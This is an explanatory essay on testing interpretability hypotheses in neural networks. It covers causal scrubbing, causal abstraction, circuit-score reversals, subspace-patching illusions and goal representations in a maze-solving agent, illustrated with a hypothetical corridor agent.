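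### Two graphs and a correspondence

The researcher has to write her explanation in three parts:

- A graph of the network, whose nodes can be heads, layers or other pieces. She may redraw the network however she likes, provided that the outputs stay the same on every input in the dataset.
- A smaller graph of the interpretation, whose nodes compute things that people understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
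- A correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Every arrow in the interpretation must have a counterpart in the network.

The method tests whether the activations at a network node are interchangeable whenever two inputs give the same value at the matching node of the interpretation. This is a weaker claim than one about what "greater than 3" looks like as an activation, which the correspondence doesn't specify. If a part of the network has no match, the researcher is claiming that it doesn't matter, so its activations may come from any input.

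Redwood Research's small example is a network that receives three numbers and answers whether either of the first two exceeds 3. In the proposed explanation, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another node, C, and the third number are irrelevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "yes". The algorithm works backward from the output:

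1. For D, it picks a random input that also calls for "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it picks an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on the first check, such as (9, 2, 1). A receives the 9, while the other two numbers it sees come from an unrelated input.
3. For B, it picks an input that matches (8, 0, 4) on the second check, such as (1, 3, 8). B's check now fails, although it succeeded on the original input.
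4. For C, it picks any input at all.

D then combines activations from several inputs, and if the explanation is right, the network should still answer "yes". Suppose the explanation says A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, but A really checks whether it is greater than 4. The algorithm can give A any number above 3, so it will sometimes give A a 4, and A's check will fail. When B's check fails too, the answer will wrongly change to "no".

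The researcher repeats this for many inputs and measures the average loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answers. She scores the explanation by

share of loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss is what the network gets if someone randomly reassigns the correct answers among the inputs. An explanation that leaves the average loss unchanged scores 100%. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

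### Why resample

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with its value on another randomly chosen input. Many researchers instead set the activation to zero or to its average, and Wang and colleagues used averages in the name-completion circuit. Redwood Research objects that this tests the wrong claim. When researchers call a component irrelevant, they usually mean that its response to the particular input doesn't matter, not that the network would work just as well without it. A resampled activation is a normal output of the component but doesn't depend on the current input, whereas an average may be a value the component never produces.

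*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the team's longer write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes a network with a backup module that takes over when the main one is inactive. Zeroing the main module activates the backup, so the main module appears unused. Resampling instead gives the main module a normal activation from the wrong input, so the backup stays off and performance drops. Similarly, replacing room A's goal representation with room B's is less likely than deleting it to activate a backup copy of the goal.

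### Parentheses and repeated text

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer that judges whether strings of up to 40 parentheses are balanced. The transformer was right on 99.99% of random strings. They first proposed that two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses while a third checks that every opening parenthesis is closed later in the string, and then they refined this explanation.

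| Explanation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| Adding how those two heads get their information | 88% |
| Adding instead how the third head checks each position | 84% |
| Making both additions | 72% |

The last three explanations are more specific, so they permit more swaps and are harder to satisfy. The final version can combine pieces of 51 different strings, and one piece that wrongly signals "unbalanced" may be enough to change the answer.

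These percentages are hard to interpret. The original proposal scored 88% despite leaving out a check that two of the heads perform, and Chan and colleagues say they could not have known from this score alone that anything was missing. The 72% explanation has a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The explanation still scores well above zero because the network is nearly certain of every answer, which makes the shuffled loss very high (4.30).

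In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team also tested the standard explanation of induction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later used path patching to show was incomplete. The team's model had two layers and no MLPs, and feeding unrelated text to its two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The team first tested the claims about the heads' three kinds of input separately. Scrubbing according to the claim about values avoided 90% of this increase, compared with 79% for keys and 51% for queries. Scrubbing according to all three claims together avoided only 35%.

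They raised the score from 35% to 62% by letting every first-layer head contribute through its average attention, and to 76% by letting the keys and queries depend on the last three tokens. Leaving four first-layer heads entirely alone brought the score to 91%, but the researchers considered that explanation too vague. A more specific version, in which three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token, recovered 86%. The gain from 35% to 86% shows that the test can guide research, but an explanation may also score higher because it claims less.

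Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote in a comment on the original post that he didn't know what scores like 20% or 50% meant. He suggested also judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the network. The poor scores helped convince him that interpretability would not produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and his team stopped working on it.

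### Wrong explanations that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits from left to right. They proposed all 24 possible orders of addition as explanations, and the scrubbed loss was generally worse the more the proposed order differed from the real one. For the input 4, 9, 6, 1, the program first computes 4 + 9. Under the explanation that this step adds the last two digits, causal scrubbing could replace the 13 with the first sum from any input whose last two digits add to 7. For the input 0, 2, 3, 4, the first sum is 2, and this swap alone would change the total from 20 to 9.

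All 24 orders give the same total, so the method can distinguish explanations with the same final output if they disagree about intermediate steps. Inside a single node, it can't distinguish functions that are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether 1/x is less than 1/y and explained it with one node that tests whether x is greater than y. The two tests are equivalent for the positive numbers they used, so the explanation passed perfectly even though the program works differently. In the same way, a single node labeled "finds the right door" would describe both a network that searches the map and one that has memorized every map in the dataset.

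A more serious failure is cancellation, in which an explanation makes the network do better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average unchanged. Scheurer and colleagues used the XOR task, where the right answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Their model returned the first bit, which is right half the time, so its average error was 0.5. The proposed explanation was that it returned the *second* bit. This allows the algorithm to resample the first bit, which makes the answer random but leaves the average error at about 0.5.

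That model is no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with a better one. In another of their examples, a program adds up a list but always gives a total 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1, and the explanation wrongly treats it as irrelevant. Resampling it leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time, and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

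Something similar seems to have happened in the parentheses experiment. When Chan and colleagues split the third head's input at each position into four parts and let the algorithm draw them from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They rejected the higher score because mixing the parts had only diluted signals that their explanation failed to describe.

One remedy is to look at the loss on individual examples, as Scheurer and colleagues recommend. In the XOR example, scrubbing raises the expected error from 0 to 0.5 on two of the four inputs and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 on the other two. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path-patching score averages the absolute change on each example, so decreases in error can't offset increases, and the false explanation would score 0%.

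Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary add detail to the explanation to see whether the average changes. In the XOR case, the adversary could forbid the swaps that happen to help, so the model would stay wrong on the inputs 01 and 11. Resampling would still damage its answers to 00 and 10, so the average error would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The researchers don't yet know how to combine two explanations that redraw the network in incompatible ways.

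### Steering and priming as rival explanations

The corridor task has the same structure as XOR, because the right door depends on both the named room and the map. A network that only primes is like the model that returns the first bit.

We can write steering and priming as rival explanations. In both, one node stands for the named room and matches the goal representation, while another stands for the answer and matches the last component before the output. The steering explanation also has a node for the map, and its answer node picks the door that leads to the named room. In the priming explanation, the answer depends only on the room's name. The two permit these replacements:

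| Part of the network | Steering explanation | Priming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal representation | From any prompt that names the same room | From any prompt that names the same room |
| Map-reading heads | From any prompt with the same map | From any prompt |
| Answer component | From any prompt with the same correct door | From any prompt that names the same room |

If room A is on the left in every prompt, two prompts have the same correct door exactly when they name the same room, so both explanations permit the same swaps. Both explanations then score 100% on both the steering network and the priming network. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

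To separate them, the dataset has to include maps with the rooms swapped. If half of the prompts have such maps, the results are:

| Network | Explanation | Correct before scrubbing | Correct after scrubbing | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Steering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steering | Priming | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Priming | Priming | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Priming | Steering | 50% | 50% | 50% |

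The priming explanation clearly fails on the steering network. But the steering explanation passes on the priming network if the researcher looks only at average performance. Each swap only exchanges results between prompts with the same correct door, so the average can't change. For example, if 10% of the maps have the rooms swapped, the priming network is right 90% of the time both before and after scrubbing, but on those unusual maps, scrubbing takes it from always wrong to right 90% of the time.

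A researcher testing whether a goal representation steers the output should therefore compare each scrubbed answer with the network's own earlier answer. In this example, only 82% of the answers would match. An adversary who only added detail to the explanation would miss the problem, because every remaining swap would still preserve the correct door. Choosing the worst permitted swap would reveal it, because the adversary could always take the answer component from a prompt with a swapped map and make every answer wrong.

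Cancellation can also hide priming in an agent that mostly steers. In the path-patching example, if the MLP uses the map, the agent favors the correct door by 4 points on the original map and by 2 on the swapped one, because priming adds 1 point on the original map and subtracts 1 on the swapped map. Suppose a researcher explains this agent by steering alone and resamples the direct route. The margin on either map then becomes 4 or 2 at random. If all the prompts use the original map, the average margin falls from 4 to 3, and she can see that her explanation is incomplete. If half use the swapped map, the average is 3 before and after. So a mix of both maps, which separates pure steering from pure priming, can make an agent that does both look like it only steers, unless she checks each map separately.

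### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should preserve the correct answer. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the answer and check whether it changes as predicted. This is the usual test in causal abstraction, a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for neural networks. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, the theory's name for activation patching. They patch matching parts of the algorithm and the network, then measure how often the outputs agree, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

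In the corridor, suppose a prompt names room A, which the map shows on the right. The experimenter then inserts room B's goal representation. The steering algorithm predicts "left" because room B is on the left, but the priming network answers "right". If half of the maps have the rooms swapped, the steering network agrees with the steering algorithm on 100% of tests and the priming network on 50%. Cancellation isn't a problem, because each test has its own prediction. However, if room A is always on the left, both networks score 100%, so this method needs varied maps as much as causal scrubbing does.

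Geiger and colleagues show that many other methods, including causal scrubbing, fit the same framework. Causal mediation analysis tests a chain of three variables, from input to mediator to output. Path patching consists of interchange interventions that use the results of earlier ones. Methods that share a framework can still give different results. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three approaches in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects. A researcher who reports that an explanation passed should therefore specify which swaps she made.

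She also has to decide which part of the network to match with each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that testing the wrong matches can miss a structure the network does have. Letting a computer search for the match creates the opposite risk, which the next section covers. A flexible enough search can find a match for an algorithm the network doesn't use.

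### When a better circuit gets a lower score

Researchers use similar tests to decide which circuits to accept as explanations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal statistical tests to published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit matched the model, so both included many unnecessary connections.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether the usual scores can at least pick the better of two circuits of the same size. They replaced the signals outside each circuit and scored how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, always using resampling for this part. For the greater-than task, they instead counted acceptable years. They called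 it a reversal when the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

They started with published circuits for four tasks, including name completion and greater-than, and made variants by swapping some components for others. When they scored pairs of variants by resampling, the variant with the better score was less accurate on new prompts in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. Zeroing produced this reversal in 53.4% of pairs on greater-than, and in those pairs the better-scoring variant was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate. Averaging also produced more reversals than resampling on all four tasks. These results support Redwood Research's choice of resampling, though the comparison favors that method because the check on new prompts used it too.

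Reversals were more common among circuits found by four automatic search methods, at 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs even with resampling. Some may reflect the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, since a tiny change in probability can change the answer when the decision is close. Geng and colleagues also point to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes what the components inside it receive, so a circuit can rank higher because it tolerates unusual inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent reversals, the better circuit ranked higher in 96. They selected these cases, so the result shows that context distortion can cause reversals but not how many it causes overall.

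The same could happen in a comparison of steering and priming circuits for the corridor agent. The steering circuit needs the goal and the map to arrive together, so replacing signals around it could easily disrupt it, whereas a direct route from "room A" to "left" has little to disrupt. If the priming circuit scores higher, the researcher should restore the intact signals to the map-reading heads and check whether it still scores higher.

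## Checking that the intervention did not create the route

Restoring intact signals helps when an intervention has broken a route that the network normally uses. An intervention can also open a route that the network never uses on its own. For example, the patched corridor agent might pick the door that matches whatever goal the experimenter inserts, even though the unpatched agent ignores its goal representation.

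The risk is greatest when experimenters patch only part of an activation. They often want to, because one layer carries many kinds of information and replacing all of it could change more than the goal. In the simplest case they choose a direction v, a vector of length 1, and change the activation only along that direction:

patched activation = old activation + (v · new activation − v · old activation) v.

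This is called subspace patching. Many researchers find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains v until patching along it produces the answers that a proposed algorithm predicts.

### A route through a dormant unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. It takes in a number x and computes

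h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Suppose x is +4 when the instruction names room A and −4 when it names room B, and y is the corridor agent's logit difference. The units then have these roles:

- Unit 1 is disconnected. It carries the goal, but its outgoing weight is 0, so changing it never affects the answer.
- Unit 2 is dormant. It is 0 on every input, although any other value would affect the answer.
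- Unit 3 is active. It carries the goal and drives the answer.

Unit 1 is like the idle goal representation described earlier, and unit 3 is like the separate copy of the instruction. Now patch from the room B run into the room A run along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes units 1 and 2. Between the two runs, unit 1 differs by −8 and unit 2 doesn't differ at all. The patch spreads the difference over both, so (4, 0, 4) becomes (0, −4, 4), and the output is

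y = 0·0 + 2·(−4) + 1·4 = −4.

The answer flips to "right", as it would if we had patched unit 3. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone does not change the answer. The mixed direction gets its information about the goal from unit 1 and its influence on the answer from unit 2. A search that scores directions only by whether they flip the answer would not favor unit 3 over the mixed direction.

### The name-completion circuit again

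Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the signal that determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name. They searched separately in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
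|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The minus sign means that patching the whole MLP raised the logit difference by 8%, making the model slightly more confident in the right name. Patching one direction within the layer therefore pushed the model strongly toward the wrong name, while patching the whole layer pushed it slightly toward the right one. This can happen in an MLP because many of its hidden dimensions don't affect its output. This one has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected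 from the output.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the most convincing part of their case, because random weights can't contain anything the model learned about names.

The real layer could still contain two signals about position that normally cancel, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any particular layer. But they expect almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and they doubt that exact cancellation is that common.

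Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about how the network represents information, and that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, lowering unit 2 by 1 while raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's direction counts as disconnected. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, only 20% of unit 3's effect remains.

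That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. They expected rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov's code does, to weaken the effect further, but in this network rescaling restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the mixed direction, which keeps 40% without it. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out unit 3. Removing only unit 1 would work, but we know to do that only because someone has told us what each unit does.

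Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 search failed. The MLP direction it found switched the answer in 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. A logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example if the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component responsible for half of a shift still matters, since circuits often divide a signal among several components. Both groups conclude that the model doesn't get the position from this MLP, but they disagree about what to call a route that is active only under a patch. The name matters little for our question, because such a route does not steer the unpatched network.

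The dispute over factual recall is more relevant to goals. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it only had to return the other prompt's answer. A corridor direction trained on one pair of prompts would have the same flaw, because it could produce "right" without representing any goal.

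### Activations that natural inputs never produce

No input to the three-unit network produces (0, −4, 4), because unit 2 is always 0 in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that interventions often create such unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes contain every point made by combining coordinates in this way.

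They also tested three common methods of altering activations in Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from learned features, and distributed alignment search (DAS). With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

Some of this divergence is harmless. If later layers depend only on whether an activation is positive, changing it from 3 to 5 may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Whether the divergence matters also depends on the claim being tested. If later layers cancel a change, it doesn't affect a claim about the answer, but it may affect a claim about the layers in between.

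Other divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, a small network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, never the third. The researcher takes a B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), and adds the average difference between the classes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs "A", but only because the intervention activated the third unit. The result seems to confirm that the researcher has found how the network classifies inputs as A, although the network doesn't classify any natural A input that way.

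A patch can also cause changes that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues gave the network a third possible answer, C, and an extra number representing the context. The patched network answers "A" as intended when that number is 0.5, but answers "C" when the number is 0.9. No natural activation in the example would cause a "C" at that value. Similarly, a patched goal might work on every two-door map but cause the wrong behavior when there is a third door.

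Grant and colleagues trained the alignment search to keep patched activations close to the average natural activation with the same variable values. On an artificial task, this cut a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. The resulting alignments were also more accurate on classes outside the training set, and differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. They caution that staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

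### Training for a larger effect

In GPT-2 small, the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by more than the whole stream did, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can outdo the whole that contains it. For small changes, patching along a direction d has the effect

effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two runs' activations and w is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Effects along perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole activation. A part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the rest pulls the output back.

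If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching everything has an effect of 1, patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. Patching along the halfway direction has a larger effect than patching everything because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, on which the two runs don't differ. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching everything does nothing, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5 because that direction again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

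DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the target answer, so it favors directions with inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. They began with the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. In 1,103 of the 1,168 model-task combinations that met their criteria for data and a measurable effect, the DAS direction had a larger effect than changing the prompt. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the actual effect of changing the prompt, the direction's effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

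In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the prompt's full effect.

Patching some DAS directions had a much larger effect than patching the whole activation. In one movie-review task, patching the whole activation at a verb reproduced 9% of the prompt's effect, while patching only the DAS direction reproduced 86%. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this excess, so the direction had worked mostly by changing where later heads attended. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but preserved 90% of the effect of whole-activation patching.

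A learned direction could likewise make the corridor agent attend to a goal representation that it normally ignores. If later layers then combined that representation with the map, path patching would find a convincing steering route in the patched network.

A direction can be right even when its measured effect is inflated. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The comparison with the whole activation measures how much of the effect the network produces itself, but showing that a direction carries the goal requires other evidence.

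### A mapping that fits any algorithm

DAS patches along straight directions, but a network may encode some information in a curved arrangement that no straight direction captures. Researchers could use a more flexible mapping to translate an activation into the variables of the proposed algorithm, change one variable, and translate the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily flexible. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activation. In experiments, their mappings scored 100% on the name-completion task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm for this task with small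 trained models that can't do it.

In the corridor example, suppose a network only primes, but its activations still contain the map. When the experimenter swaps the goal, a flexible mapping could compute the right door from the map in the activation and return an activation that makes the network output that door. The network would appear to steer, although the mapping had used the map to find the door. Swapping the rooms wouldn't reveal this, because the mapping can respond to the new map too.

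The proof doesn't apply if the mapping is restricted to straight directions, but that restriction assumes the network encodes its variables that way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. They did find that as models trained, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect score. A researcher could therefore report the simplest mapping that works and compare it with the simplest one that works on an untrained network. But Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even a single straight direction can produce inflated effects.

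### Checks to run on a learned goal direction

A researcher who has found a direction that makes the corridor agent switch doors should first patch the whole activation at the same place, using prompts that differ only in the goal. If that has no effect, she has no good evidence that the network uses the goal there. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, she should attribute the excess to the training. Tanyel and Ayvaz estimate that their version of this comparison needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. But the false route in the three-unit network would pass this comparison, because the whole activation includes unit 3 and both patches lower the output by 8.

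Next, she should remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. In an MLP, she can find that part from the outgoing weights. In the residual stream, at least one later component usually reads each part, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name movers don't read. A fall like the one from 46.7% to 13.5% is a warning that the intervention may have created the route, though unit 3 shows that it isn't proof.

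She can measure the distance between the patched activations and natural ones from prompts with the intended goal and the same map. The distance between two sets of natural activations gives a baseline. She should also look for units that become active only after the patch, since the average distance could be small even if one unit behaves like the third in Grant's example.

Then she can move the activation equally far in many random directions. If these also tend to produce "right", the learned direction may just be disrupting the network, as the climber's nerves disrupted his grip. The Sokoban experiments in the next section use random probes as a similar control. Beating random directions is only weak evidence, however, because training selects the learned direction for its large effect. She should also repeat the search after randomizing the weights of the layer. If the search still succeeds,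 its success in the trained network is little evidence of what the network learned.

Finally, she should keep the direction fixed and test it in new contexts, such as swapped rooms, reworded instructions and corridors with more doors. Hidden pathways may show up as answers that fit neither goal. She can't test every context, but if a direction trained on two-door maps also makes the network pick the correct door out of six, it would be hard to dismiss as a product of the search, which never optimized for those answers.

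## Changing the goal and the situation together in game-playing agents

Testing a goal direction on new maps shows whether it still works there. If the experimenter also changes the goal on each map, she can calculate how much of its effect is steering. Suppose she overwrites the goal representation in two corridor agents, one that only steers and one that only primes, and records the logit difference between "left" and "right":

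| Goal representation | Map | Steering network | Priming network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | A on the left | +4 | +4 |
| Room B | A on the left | −4 | −4 |
| Room A | A on the right | −4 | +4 |
| Room B | A on the right | +4 | −4 |

On the original map, replacing room A's representation with room B's lowers the score by 8 points in both networks. On the swapped map, the same replacement raises the score by 8 points in the steering network and lowers it by 8 in the priming network. The goal's effect therefore differs between the maps by 16 points if the network steers and by 0 if it primes.

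Many agents may do some of each. We can write the score as

score = S·g·m + P·g,

where g is +1 for room A and −1 for room B, m is +1 when room A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, S is the strength of steering, and P is the strength of priming. Replacing A with B changes the score by −2S − 2P on the original map and by 2S − 2P on the swapped one. The difference between these effects is 4S, and their sum is −4P. For the agent in the path-patching example whose MLP uses the map, the effects are −8 and +4, so S is 3 and P is 1. A general preference for one door cancels out, because each comparison keeps the map fixed.

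This is an interaction between the goal and the map, which the earlier mediation example couldn't measure because it kept the map fixed.

### What the calculation leaves open

Two goals and two maps make only four cases, so a network could reach 16 points by memorizing four answers. With six rooms behind six doors, there are 720 layouts and 4,320 combinations of goal and layout. A network that had memorized whole layouts would fail on layouts it had not seen in training, but a network with 36 rules, such as "if the goal is room A and room A is behind door 3, choose door 3", would pass on all of them. That seems right, because such a network does use the goal and the map together to pick the door, even though its rules are simple.

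The result also depends on which run the experimenter takes the new representation from. Suppose she has found a pattern in a late layer that carries the chosen door rather than the goal. On the swapped map, the run for room B contains the pattern for "left". If she inserts it into the run for room A on the same map, the score rises by 8, as if she had changed the goal. To tell a door pattern from a goal representation, she can take room B's representation from a run on the other map instead. A representation of the goal should still send the agent left, where room B is on the swapped map. The late pattern would carry "right", which is already the agent's answer, so inserting it would change nothing.

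An intermediate result can also be ambiguous. Suppose room A's representation steers, but room B's disrupts the map-reading heads and makes the agent always answer "right". Replacing A with B then changes the score by −8 on the original map and by 0 on the swapped one, so S and P are both 2. An agent that steers and primes equally with either goal has the same S and P. The experimenter can tell the two agents apart by looking at the four scores separately. With room B as the goal, the first agent scores −4 on both maps, while the second scores −4 on one and 0 on the other.

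### A mouse in a maze

Game-playing networks suit this kind of experiment because researchers can redraw the board and see where the agent goes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, it earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes toward the top right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues something other than the goal its designers intended. The training mazes are ambiguous in the same way as a corridor where room A was on the left in every training example.

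Mini and colleagues first tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4% using three distances, including the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Straight-line distance improved the prediction even when the model already had the number of steps, although it doesn't affect how soon the mouse can reach the cheese. The cheese seems to attract the mouse more when it looks close.

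The network is convolutional, so its layers compute grids of numbers, called channels, that are laid out like the image of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, and Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them have high values where the cheese is. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze, as in causal scrubbing. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

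The other maze also had different walls, so if the channels had carried a route or a next move, importing them should have caused many errors even when the cheese was in the same place. They seem to carry mainly a location, which later layers combine with the walls of the current maze. They can't carry only the location, because then the 11% would have been zero.

Another measure gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the mouse's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

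| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

By this measure, about 70% of the change from replacing the cheese-tracking channels occurs even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues say this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location. The average includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters, such as corridors with only one sensible way forward, so the decision squares are probably the better test. Still, these numbers are a reason not to call the channels a clean representation.

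Mini and colleagues also tried moving the target by hand. They changed one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 in one of the channels, channel 55, where values are usually much smaller. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored it, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

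To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, made each square the target in turn, and calculated the average probability of the correct move along the direct path to it, using a geometric average so that long and short paths are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, these scores mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking straight to the target. The mouse could still arrive after a detour, so these figures understate how often the edit works. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find.

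### A goal or a belief?

A skeptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the 11 channels represent a goal. Perhaps they record where the cheese is, while the tendency to seek cheese is somewhere else in the network. Editing channel 55 would then be like misleading someone about where her keys are, so that she still wants them but looks in a different room.

The best evidence for this objection comes from another of Mini and colleagues' experiments. They recorded the activations at the mouse's starting square with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. But adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, and subtracting it worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented a desire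 for cheese, we might expect adding it to increase cheese-seeking and subtracting it to work in any maze. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. These results make sense if the edit hides the cheese from the mouse.

One could reply that any goal in a network must consist of parts that are not goals. A channel that draws the mouse to whatever location it marks could be one of those parts, even if by itself it only records a location. The definition of a goal representation used here allows this, since the channels carry information about where the mouse is to end up. But the same definition fits a belief about the cheese's location if the mouse seeks only cheese.

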